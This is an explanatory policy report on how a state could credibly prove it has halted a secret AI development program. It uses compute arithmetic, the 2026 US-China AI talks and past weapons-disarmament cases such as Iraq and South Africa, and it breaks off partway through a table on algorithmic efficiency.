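# How a State Could Prove That a Secret AI Program Has Stopped

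## What it means to halt a secret AI program

A halt is a declared stop, for a fixed time or indefinitely, to specified work that makes AI systems more capable. A classified program is one whose existence, budget, sites or results are legally secret. A government that halts work in such a program must persuade rival states and its own citizens that it has given up something they were never supposed to know about. No government has publicly announced a halt of this kind, so any account of how one would go has to draw on theory, proposals for checking limits to AI development, and secret weapons programs that ended. These sources are not equally good evidence.

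### The parts of a program

The kind of state program that worries rivals would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, or superintelligence, a system far better at that work than people are. The bulkiest part of such a program is its computing capacity, or compute, which consists of thousands of specialized chips in data centers, wired together so that they can work on one job. Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of a single H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. The chips also need a great deal of electricity. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, uses a figure of 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip before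 cooling.

The other parts are small. Model weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions or more, that a model learns in training and that determine what it does. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, so a finished model fits on a single hard drive. The algorithms, which are the methods researchers use to turn chips and data into a good model, take up even less space, and some exist only in researchers' heads. A state could therefore shut down a data center in view of foreign satellites and still keep the model trained there in a safe.

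### Training, inference and scaling

Training creates or improves a model. The chips run the model on examples or tasks, measure how far its output falls short, adjust the weights to reduce the shortfall, and repeat this for weeks or months. Inference uses a finished model, without changing its weights, to do things like answer questions. Both activities use the same kinds of chips, often in the same building. A state that halts its program will probably want to continue inference, because its ministries, hospitals and armed forces may depend on models they already have. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether training had stopped just from seeing that a data center was still warm and busy.

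The line between training and inference is also blurry. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts a task many times, which is inference, and the developer then adjusts the weights to favor the better attempts, which is training. A finished model can also write code and run experiments for its successor. Defining what counts as stopped is therefore a separate drafting problem.

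Scaling means making AI more capable by using more computation, data or hardware. The computation in a training run, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, is a product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved in practice × seconds of running

Berg and Ho used this arithmetic to estimate what the United States could do if it spent as much on AI as it spent on the Apollo program at its peak, 0.8% of national output, or about $244 billion a year today. They assumed three years of such spending, with a fifth going to costs other than hardware, and a 100-day run with the chips at 40% of their top speed. This gave 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A second estimate, based on the trend in Nvidia's sales, gave 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Their headline figure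 is 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, around 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. They think a national project could bring scaling forward by about two years, and that pooling the chips American companies already own would bring it forward by about one. A rival that suspects a secret program is worried about this kind of jump.

The formula also implies that a cheating state can make up for fewer chips by running them longer. Half as many chips running for twice as long perform the same number of operations, so a small hidden cluster becomes a serious concern if nobody finds it for a year. Time and chips are not fully interchangeable, though. Berg and Ho point out that large runs need preliminary experiments, which take time however much hardware a project has.

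### What classification hides

Governments classify information by the harm they expect from its release, and they give access to people who hold a clearance and need the information for their work. US special access programs restrict access further. Officials keep a list of the people who may know about each one, and sometimes even the program's existence is secret.

Money is the easiest thing to hide. The US government publishes its total yearly spending on national intelligence but almost no breakdown of it, and funds for a secret program can be included in a larger account with an unremarkable name. Sites can be placed inside an existing base or held under a contractor's name. Results stay unpublished, and the people who obtained them sign secrecy agreements that still bind them after they leave.

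The sites of a secret AI program can be harder to identify than bomb factories were, because private companies own many of the relevant chips and employ many of the people who know how to use them. A government could rent or requisition part of a commercial data center, and almost nobody would know whose computing jobs were running there, even if the building itself was well known.

### Proposals, forecasts and programs

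Berg and Ho recount that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress created the commission to advise it, and the commission cannot start such a program itself.

Five months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had forecast something similar in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028, and stressed that this was a prediction rather than a wish. The project could be a joint venture between AI labs, cloud companies and the government, without nationalization. The labs would then have roughly the same relationship with the Defense Department as Boeing or Lockheed Martin. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring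 and less freedom to leave, while builders put up a trillion-dollar cluster in record time. Aschenbrenner also thought it likely that China would by then have a formidable effort of its own. The forecast period has barely begun, so it is too early to judge whether he was right.

A scenario in Aschenbrenner's chapter shows why a government might want to halt its AI program but be afraid to. Safety tests on the newest model give ambiguous results, and somebody suggests delaying the next training run by three months. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Pausing would be much easier for that government if it and its rival could each trust that the other had paused.

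*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) covers how to set up a national project and secure it against espionage and sabotage, and starts from the view that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. Berg and Ho say they are not predicting a national project. These documents describe a possible program in some detail, but none of them is evidence that one exists.

Official statements do not settle whether a secret program exists either. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was still saying that American AI labs had to keep their technological lead over China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The remark is about equally consistent with private companies doing all the leading work and with an unacknowledged government program running alongside them, since officials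 who knew of such a program would have good reason to say the same thing.

### An invented case

There are no figures from a real halt, so this example uses invented ones. A state has declared 1,000,000 H100-equivalents and announced a halt. A rival suspects that the state has another 100,000 at an undeclared site.

| | Declared | Suspected |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
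| Power for the servers | about 1.3 gigawatts | about 130 megawatts |
| Power with a tenth added for cooling and other overhead | about 1.4 gigawatts | about 140 megawatts |
| Possible training compute in 100 days | about 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP | about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The power figures follow from Berg and Ho's number for an eight-chip server, and the last row scales down their estimate for 27 million H100-equivalents. They estimate that New York City uses 5.7 gigawatts on average. The declared chips would draw nearly a quarter of that, and the suspected ones a little over 2%.

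A tenth of the declared fleet could perform 1.1 × 10²⁷ operations. That is about fifty times the computation used to train GPT-4, and between two and three times what Berg and Ho give for Grok 3, the largest training run they knew of in July 2025. The largest runs have grown since then, but a rival could hardly ignore a secret project of that size, especially if everyone else had stopped.

The 130-megawatt figure also makes the rival's search look too easy, because it assumes H100s, and newer chips do the same work with less electricity. Berg and Ho's national project would need 7.4 gigawatts for its 27 million H100-equivalents, or about 270 watts each. That is partly because they expect hardware to become 40% more efficient every year and partly because they assume that the chips do only 40% of the work they could. On those assumptions, the hidden cluster would draw less than 30 megawatts.

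The rival also cannot easily settle the question by counting chips. If the suspicion is right, the state owns 1.1 million H100-equivalents and has left out about 9% of them. A rival whose estimate of the total could be off by 10% in either direction cannot tell from that estimate alone whether the missing chips exist.

### Stopped now, and stopped for good

To prove a halt, a state has to show both that the work has stopped and that it will stay stopped. Evidence that settles one of these questions may not help with the other. Suppose that inspectors visit every declared hall and find all million chips idle. The rival has learned something about those sites on that day, but very little about the 100,000 chips outside them, and not much about whether work will resume by next spring.

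The state knows whether the work has now stopped, but its rival does not, and better observation would help the rival find out. The hard part is checking that the state's declaration is complete, meaning that it omits nothing it should contain. Inspectors can visit every site on a list, but no number of those visits will reveal a site that the state left off.

Even a rival that could see everything could not be sure that the work would stay stopped. A government can stop sincerely and later find reasons to resume, because war threatens, new leaders take office, or another country announces a breakthrough. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a government makes an honest promise but may later do better by breaking it.

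What a halt means depends partly on restart time, which is how long the program would need to resume the forbidden work. That time could be short, because the weights and algorithms survive a shutdown and idle chips need only be switched on again. Dismantling a data center would lengthen it, though perhaps by less than one would hope. Berg and Ho note that Elon Musk's xAI built its Colossus cluster in just over four months, when sixteen months for a similar project would normally count as very impressive. Power plants take longer. Judging by past projects, one of more than three gigawatts takes around five years to build, although Berg and Ho expect that a determined government could shorten this considerably. The state's power supply may therefore deserve as much attention as its data centers.

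An action that eases one of the two doubts can also leave the other unresolved. A state with 100,000 hidden chips could publicly scrap some declared ones and still have the hidden ones to use. Scrapping the declared chips would make the declared program slower to restart but would provide no evidence about the hidden program.

### Who needs convincing, and what they can see

Rival governments have the best surveillance. Their national technical means, which include satellites and intercepted signals, can detect large construction works, electrical substations, cooling equipment and waste heat. Their spies and trade records may also help show where chips went. However, satellite images don't show which computation the chips are performing, so a hall of chips training a model can look much the same as one answering questions.

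The state's own legislature has powers that no foreign government has. It approves funding, it can summon officials, and some of its members can read secret documents. But it depends heavily on what the executive chooses to disclose, and the reporting rules for special access programs can limit even those disclosures to a handful of members. Few legislators could tell a training run from inference without expert help.

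The public sees the least, relying on the press, occasional leaks, planning applications, complaints about electricity prices, and perhaps signs that several well-known researchers have stopped publishing. A foreign intelligence service may well know more about a secret site than the country's own citizens do.

A method of reassuring one of these audiences is often unsuitable for another. A closed briefing might satisfy a legislative committee but do nothing to reassure a rival. A published inventory of sites would reach everyone, including states and thieves from whom the government would rather withhold it.

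### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China, the two states to which this question is most relevant, have begun to talk about AI. When President Trump visited China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) notes that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. By mid-November the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in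 November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Bessent described the dialogue as a place to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It involves no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for coordination against the security risks of AI and for keeping it under human control (Xiong, ed., *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed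 to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

These public accounts mention no agreement between the two governments to verify anything about AI development, limit training, declare chips or sites, or allow inspections. An incident channel relies on each government to report on itself, and an understanding about who decides on a military strike concerns the use of AI and does not limit what either country builds. The American side has been wary of going further. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow quoted by EconoTimes, thought that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust between the governments could hinder progress.

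## Past secret weapons programs that stopped, and whether rivals believed it

The talks of 2026 have not yet required either government to prove that it has stopped anything. Governments that gave up secret weapons have faced that task, and historians know five cases well enough to compare them. Iraq after 1991 and the United States after 1969 did stop, but their rivals doubted it for years. South Africa, the Soviet Union and later Russia let foreign experts in to check, with better results, although their cases also differed from the first two in other ways.

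### Iraq, 1991

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council passed Resolution 687 on April 3, 1991, ordering Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometers. The resolution made relief from economic sanctions depend on cooperation with inspectors. A new UN commission, UNSCOM, was responsible for the chemical, biological and missile programs, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was responsible for the nuclear program.

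Iraq's first declarations left out a great deal. *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly, 2025) draws on Iraqi records that American-led forces captured in 2003, including recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers. In the spring of 1991, Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, told the scientist preparing the nuclear declaration to include only activities that foreigners already knew about. In late June, Iraqi guards kept inspectors out of two sites and fired warning shots over their heads, but the inspectors still got video and photographs of hidden uranium enrichment equipment.

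The leadership feared another war. Mahmud Bilal, a scientist in the chemical weapons program, was ordered to destroy all the hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. When he said this was impossible, he was told to use the resources of the air force and the missile force. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for the US government after the 2003 invasion, reconstructed what followed, largely from Bilal's account. The Iraqis mixed 157 tons of an ingredient for the nerve agent VX into soil near Fallujah, dumped 1.5 tons of spoiled VX, and wrecked bombs and warheads at sites around the country. They forgot about ten tons of a mustard gas ingredient and burned it a month later. They did all this without inspectors present, finishing most of the work in July and the rest by the end of the year.

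In March 1992 Iraq told UNSCOM about some of the missiles and chemical munitions it had destroyed, but not about the biological weapons. By then it would have struggled to prove its account, because it had also destroyed records that could have confirmed it, according to a 2004 CIA review quoted by Pauly. Iraq had a motive to destroy them, since any proof that it had destroyed a weapon was also proof that it had owned one. For example, officials hid the papers on the disposal of missile propellant because those papers would have revealed that Iraq had been making its own oxidizer.

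UNSCOM's inspectors dug up the remains of 43 to 45 of the 45 chemical and biological missile warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed, but digging could not show that Iraq had never had more than 45. They also saw fragments consistent with the 527 bombs for which Iraq supplied documents. They could not establish how much VX Iraq had destroyed, and they never found out what happened to 550 mustard-filled artillery shells that Iraq claimed to have lost. The US Congressional Research Service (2004) concluded that UNSCOM had made considerable progress in dismantling Iraq's weapons but could not verify the claim that all of them were gone.

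On August 7, 1995, Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to inspectors and American intelligence officers. Officials in Baghdad assumed he would tell them everything, so they packed boxes with microfiches, computer disks, videotapes and photographs, locked them in a henhouse on a chicken farm that Kamil owned, and dropped a hint to the inspectors. The CIA later judged that this was a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment ended that year.

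The new material made matters worse at the time. It included work on biological bombs, warheads and spray tanks that the UN had not suspected, and it convinced Western analysts that Iraq was very good at deception. UNSCOM began investigating how Iraq had hidden things and asked for access to more military sites and to Saddam's palaces. Iraqi leaders took this as proof that the inspections were a pretext for overthrowing them. Saddam complained in 1998 that UNSCOM's former head had credited Iraq with meeting 95% of the demands, and that the other 5% might take ten more years.

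Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998 and readmitted inspectors only in late 2002, under threat of invasion, when it had little left to show them. The United States invaded the following March. Duelfer, who oversaw the Survey Group's final report, writes in *Finding the Truth* that the group searched from May 2003 to September 2004. *Regime Strategic Intent*, the part of that report on Saddam's aims, concluded that Iraq's capability had essentially disappeared in 1991, thirteen years before the search settled the question. A later CIA review, quoted in The Siasat Daily's *CIA document reveals US analytic errors before Iraq war*, conceded that Iraq's statements had been mostly accurate by the end of 1995 and that analysts had spent too little time on the possibility that Iraq had changed.

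The Survey Group's evidence had gaps. Its experts fully examined less than 0.25% of more than 10,000 weapons caches, and from May 2004 it recovered dozens of old chemical munitions. It also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild the weapons once sanctions ended and the economy recovered. So although Iraq had disarmed, people had reason to doubt that it would stay disarmed.

### The United States, 1969

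On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced the end of the American offensive biological weapons program. Leitenberg told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) that the United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. American and foreign journalists watched the disposal. The halt was genuine, except that the CIA kept some toxins against orders.

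The Soviet government seemed unimpressed. In August 1972 its health minister, Boris Petrovsky, led a team of four officials around former weapons buildings due to become cancer laboratories. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) recounts that the conversion had hardly begun, so the visitors saw the site much as the Army had left it. It adds that Petrovsky later complained that the visit was superficial. A reporter for *Science* wondered whether the visitors suspected that the weapons research was continuing.

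By this time the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own program. It did so at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. Britain's draft of the treaty had provided for on-site verification, but the American and Soviet negotiators took that out, so neither country had an agreed way to check on the other. The Soviet program grew to between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities.

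Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed many former Soviet weapons scientists for a history they published in 2012. Those who had worked in secret laboratories had all attended briefings at which the KGB told them that the United States was still secretly developing biological weapons. Some thought this was a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas suspects that military scientists and planners may have believed it, but that the heads of the intelligence services, who saw the raw reports, must have known it was false. The Soviets accepted that the Army's laboratories had closed but claimed that the work had moved to universities and private companies, which a tour of a closed Army laboratory could not disprove.

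American agencies had made Nixon's announcement harder for the Soviet Union to believe. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed the Soviets false information about American chemical and biological research. After the announcement, they continued to use a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States had kept a covert offensive program, without telling the White House. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

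The two historians wrote in their history, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), that the operation's false reports may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the operation had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both statements could be true, because officials who had already decided to violate the treaty might still have made more anthrax after hearing that the Americans had some.

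Leitenberg bases his conclusion on interviews with former officials and on Central Committee papers that never mention the American messages. But the papers date from 1986 to 1992 and the decision dates from 1971, so the omission is weak evidence. The documents from the time of the decision are still secret.

An American threat was also useful to some people in Moscow. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for genetic engineering, a field in which Soviet science was far behind. According to colleagues, he said the Central Committee would pay nothing for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the biological weapons program, had colleagues who thought it was useless now that the country had so many nuclear weapons. An American program hidden in universities would have helped both men make their case.

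The doubt may never have ended. Zilinskas wrote in 2016 that the same story, with the work hidden in universities and companies, was still in use under President Putin.

### South Africa, 1989 to 1993

South Africa is the only country to have built a nuclear arsenal and then dismantled it (Möser 2025, *Disarmament dividend*). Its leaders approved a plan for seven weapons in July 1979. According to Pauly's chapter on foreign efforts to stop the program, *I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a state arms company made the weapons at a plant fifteen kilometers from the country's main nuclear center. American intelligence suspected that the weapons existed but could not prove it, and the CIA apparently never learned about the plant.

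The government negotiated in bad faith in those years. A committee in charge of the program decided to draw out inspection talks with the IAEA for as long as possible. In September 1987, when South Africa was about to lose its membership of the agency, President P. W. Botha announced that he was ready to negotiate joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The agency put off its decision, and South Africa built another warhead as late as 1989.

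F. W. de Klerk became president that September. He told a small group of ministers and officials that South Africa would become a full democracy, dismantle its weapons and join the treaty. He asked Waldo Stumpf, a senior nuclear official, to gain as much international credibility as possible from joining.

South Africa's disarmament at first resembled Iraq's. In 1990 and 1991, South African engineers took apart six finished weapons and an unfinished seventh with no foreigners present. The government also destroyed the weapon designs. The country joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and when IAEA inspectors arrived that November, it gave them an inventory of its enriched uranium without mentioning that some had come from bombs. De Klerk did not disclose the program until March 24, 1993, in a speech to parliament.

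However, South Africa had kept the uranium and the operating records of the plant that enriched it. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant splits its feed into a product with much more uranium-235 and waste with less. Since none of the material disappears, anyone who knows what went in and how much uranium-235 is left in the waste can work out what came out:

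product = feed × (feed share − waste share) ÷ (product share − waste share)

Suppose a plant processes 100 tonnes of natural uranium into material that is 90% uranium-235. If the waste contains 0.30% uranium-235, the plant has made about 458 kilograms of this material. If the waste contains 0.35%, it has made about 403. The difference of 55 kilograms is roughly the amount used in one South African bomb, so the inspectors needed detailed records as well as a general idea of how the plant worked.

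The IAEA inspectors' first calculations showed an apparent discrepancy in the amount of highly enriched uranium South Africa had declared. They went through the enrichment plant's daily operating records, interviewed staff, visited former weapons sites, and watched workers fill in the shafts South Africa had drilled for nuclear tests. In September 1993, about six months after de Klerk's speech, the IAEA reported that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced, and most governments accepted this finding.

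### The Soviet test moratorium, 1985 to 1987

The Soviet nuclear testing program was publicly known, but its results were secret. In the summer of 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, announced that testing would stop on August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The Reagan administration declined to stop its own tests. American officials called the pause propaganda, said that the Soviet Union had just hurried through a series of tests, and doubted that anyone could verify a ban on small explosions.

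Seismometers can detect a large underground explosion from thousands of kilometers away, but a small one may be lost in background noise unless an instrument is close by. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install seismometers in the region around the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. American seismologists opened the first of three stations that July. Their recordings showed that the hard rock there carried seismic waves very well, so a small test would be easier to detect than skeptics had feared.

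The stations did little to persuade anyone that large tests had stopped. Governments already knew that from their own distant instruments, and the Americans arrived eleven months into the pause. The stations contributed more to the debate over whether a lasting ban could be verified. They had no effect on how long the pause lasted. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed on February 26, 1987, after almost nineteen months. The American scientists then had to switch off their equipment during Soviet tests.

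### The plutonium reactors, 1997

In September 1997 the United States and Russia signed an agreement covering fourteen American and ten Russian reactors that had made plutonium for weapons and had already closed. Each government promised not to restart its reactors, and let the other's monitors visit and use seals to check that they stayed shut. There was never much doubt about whether these reactors were shut, because a running reactor needs fresh fuel and gives off a lot of heat.

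Three more Russian reactors were still running because they supplied heat and electricity to cities in Siberia. Rather than close them, the two governments agreed to convert them by 2000 so that they would no longer produce weapons-grade plutonium, but the plan failed. The reactors went on making plutonium until Russia had other power stations to replace them. Russia promised to keep this plutonium out of weapons and store it under American monitoring. The last reactor closed in 2010.

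### How far openness explains the difference

| Case | Records kept | Outside access | Time until believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Many destroyed in 1991, many others released in 1995 | None during the destruction; inspectors in 1991–98 and 2002–03 | Thirteen years, after an invasion |
| US biological weapons | No inventory that Soviet inspectors could audit | Journalists at the disposal; a Soviet visit in 1972 | Never clearly |
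| South Africa | Uranium production records kept, weapon designs destroyed | None during dismantling; IAEA from November 1991 | About six months after disclosure |
| Soviet test moratorium | Seismic recordings | American stations from July 1986 | Large tests almost at once; small tests and motives still in dispute when it ended |
| Plutonium reactors | Accounts of newly made plutonium | Visits and seals under the 1997 agreement | Little doubt about the closed reactors |

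The cases in which a state was believed differ from the others less in how much access outsiders had than in whether outsiders could compare the state's declaration with something it could not easily fake, such as the uranium-235 left in a waste drum or the shaking of the ground. Iraq had inspectors for more than seven years, and journalists saw the United States destroy its germs, yet both states were still doubted. South Africa was believed, although no outsider saw it take its bombs apart.

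The successes also coincided with political change. De Klerk was ending apartheid while he gave up the bomb, and he knew that foreign sanctions depended on both. Other governments had reasons to want his reforms to succeed. Gorbachev was new to office, and Russia in 1997 was no longer the enemy the Soviet Union had been. Iraq, by contrast, had the same ruler throughout. On this evidence alone, one could argue that foreign governments believed new leaders and that the inspections were a formality.

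The later history of the Soviet biological program counts against that view. Leitenberg describes how American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the program, while Gorbachev, who knew about it, denied that it existed. Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992 and promised to end it. Western aid programs then gave foreigners access to the civilian laboratories that had taken part, and these visitors became confident that the work there was now legitimate. Three Defense Ministry laboratories stayed closed to outsiders, and the US government was still questioning Russia's compliance in 2014. The country, leader and rivals were the same for both groups of laboratories. The comparison is imperfect because a government will more readily open a laboratory that has nothing to hide, but it suggests that a friendly new leader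 is not enough to convince rivals.

A rival's own motives matter too. In March 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, rejected the idea that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons, and the following year Congress made it American policy to remove Saddam. Pauly argues that Iraqi leaders stopped cooperating because they concluded that nothing they did would end the punishment. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer 2020) gives more weight to problems on the Iraqi side. Sanctions relief was unlikely if Iraq revealed more and impossible if it kept denying, and the leadership struggled to control the officials responsible for carrying out its decisions. Pauly thinks this account blames Baghdad too much.

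Another popular explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran and Israel to think he still had the weapons. Pauly found no new evidence for this in the Iraqi records. A simpler worry was that a list of sensitive sites could be used to pick targets.

Even excellent evidence may not persuade a rival that benefits from disbelief, but it can still influence other governments. France and Russia wanted to reward Iraq for partial compliance. In May 1995 Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, told Saddam that the latest UNSCOM report had frustrated both countries because it showed a gap in Iraq's account of its biological program that they could not defend. Better records might have changed the vote in the Security Council even without persuading the United States.

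The hardest explanation to rule out is that the successes involved things that are easier to measure. All three involved nuclear materials or explosions, while both failures involved biological weapons, and Iraq's also involved chemical weapons. The pattern held within Iraq too, where by 1998 the IAEA had few open questions about the nuclear program but UNSCOM still had many about VX and biological weapons. Even so, claims that Iraq had revived its nuclear program helped make the case for war in 2003.

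Nuclear inspectors have also had serious failures. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest systems for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Russian arsenals, and detecting tests. But an earlier IAEA system, designed around declared facilities, repeatedly missed secret ones, since fissile material is easy to measure only if inspectors know where it is. Iraq came close to a bomb while under inspection.

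Five cases are too few to show how much each of these factors contributed, but they suggest that a state planning to halt should keep its records, even embarrassing ones, and bring in witnesses before it destroys anything. South Africa managed without witnesses until afterward because enough material and paperwork survived to check its account.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Inspectors could reconstruct how much enriched uranium South Africa had produced because enrichment leaves waste in predictable amounts. Computation leaves nothing comparable in the chips. A data center may keep logs of its work, but its operator can delete or alter them far more easily than a state could alter the contents of thousands of waste drums.

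Counting the chips themselves would be closer to what the IAEA did, but even a small percentage gap would be a large number of chips. If the state in the invented case could account for 95% of its million declared chips (the share of the demands that Saddam thought Iraq had met), 50,000 would still be missing. Some would have failed or gone to other owners, but the rival would see the 50,000 as half of the suspected secret cluster of 100,000.

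Software poses a different problem because its owner can copy it. An ordinary ten-gigabit data center connection can transmit a two-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. UNSCOM could dig up a wrecked warhead and know that warhead would never fly, but inspectors who watched a state erase a model would know only that one copy was gone. Biological weapons are similar in this respect, since a laboratory can grow a new stockpile from one surviving vial.

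Soviet officials understood that a stockpile can be the least important part of a program. By November 1986, Leitenberg reports, they were discussing a plan to destroy their biological weapons stocks and keep the rest of the program. It included at least seven or eight production plants that could start making agents by the thousands of tons within a year of an order. A government that deleted its most advanced model in front of witnesses but kept its chips and researchers would be doing much the same thing.

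AI chips also have civilian uses, so a hall full of them may be serving hospitals, whereas any nerve gas warhead that inspectors found in Iraq was illegal. The nearest precedent is the three Russian reactors that heated cities while they made plutonium. The last of them closed almost thirteen years after the agreement, but in the meantime monitors could at least count the plutonium, a solid product.

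Training also produces no seismic signal. Satellites can pick out large buildings and sources of heat, but Iraq learned to evade this kind of surveillance. The *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004) describes how Iraq moved key equipment out of buildings and scattered it after realizing that American analysts looked for buildings with a known function. A state could try the same with chips, although splitting up a cluster makes it harder to use for one large training run.

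Baker is more hopeful about the comparison, at least for training that needs thousands of specialized chips. States have told each other where their nuclear power plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even disclosed their nuclear weapon bases, so listing data centers should not be unthinkable. By Baker's rough calculation, direct inspection costs would be similar to or lower than those states have accepted for nuclear inspections. But this depends on secure, affordable ways to check chips while protecting the owner's secrets, and in 2023 those still needed research. Baker recommends starting with a limited system that governments could strengthen quickly, because the best nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones.

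## Defining what has been stopped

Resolution 687 barred Iraq from having missiles with a range above 150 kilometers, so an inspector could measure a missile and say whether Iraq was allowed to keep it. An inspector could not check the statement "we have stopped our AI program" in the same way. To make it checkable, the state has to specify the work that has stopped, the chips and people covered, the quantity above which work counts, and the date. It also has to specify the work that will continue, because otherwise it will look as if it is cheating when it still runs its hospitals' software.

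A government could promise to stop large training runs, reinforcement learning on existing models, AI systems' research into AI, people's research into algorithms, the construction of data centers, or any combination of these.

### Large training runs

The usual starting point is a compute threshold, a number of operations that no training run may exceed. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, proposes a halt on training runs above such a threshold, while still allowing smaller runs and inference on existing models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use training compute as a proxy for risk. They think developers should ideally have to show that a system is safe before going ahead, but that researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to base an agreement on that requirement.

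Suppose the state in the invented case sets its threshold at 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. For the million declared chips:

1,000,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second

10²⁷ ÷ (4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The 100,000 suspected chips would need about 290 days, so the rival would have most of a year to find them.

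These times depend on how one counts operations. The earlier figures for this case used Berg and Ho's estimate, which implies about three times as many operations per chip. At that rate the hidden cluster would finish in about three months. Chips perform more operations per second when they use shorter, less precise numbers, so a declaration has to state the precision as well as the threshold. Otherwise two governments could disagree by a factor of two or more about the same run.

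A threshold of 10²⁷ may also be far too high. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often far fewer. Some of them advanced the frontier of what AI could do. A state with equally good methods could build similar models without coming near the threshold.

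Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations would deal with this, but the declared chips could cross it in seven hours and the hidden ones in under three days. Even a thousand chips, drawing about 1.3 megawatts, could cross it in 290 days. The state would also need much better records. A million chips provide 8.76 billion chip-hours a year, and a run of 10²⁷ operations uses about 700 million of them. To show that no such run took place, the state would have to account for at least 92% of its chips' time. To show the same for a run of 10²⁵ operations, it would have to account for more than 99.9%.

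A breach at a declared site would be hard to detect from outside. Scher and Thiergart doubt that external measurements such as power consumption could reliably distinguish training from inference if a state were trying to hide something.

### How better algorithms weaken a threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. The estimates that Barnett cites range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction per year. If the reduction is *r*-fold per year, then after *t* years:

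compute needed = original compute ÷ *r*ᵗ

A threefold yearly improvement is about 10% a month, and a sixtyfold one is about 41%. To hold capability constant, the state would have to lower its threshold every month by about 9% in the slow case and 29% in the fast one. The table shows the effect of leaving the threshold unchanged. For a model that needs 10²⁷ operations on the day of the halt, it gives the time that the 100,000 hidden chips would take to train an equally capable one later.

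| Time since the halt | Compute needed at 3× a year | Time on hidden chips | Compute needed at 60× a year | Time on hidden chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
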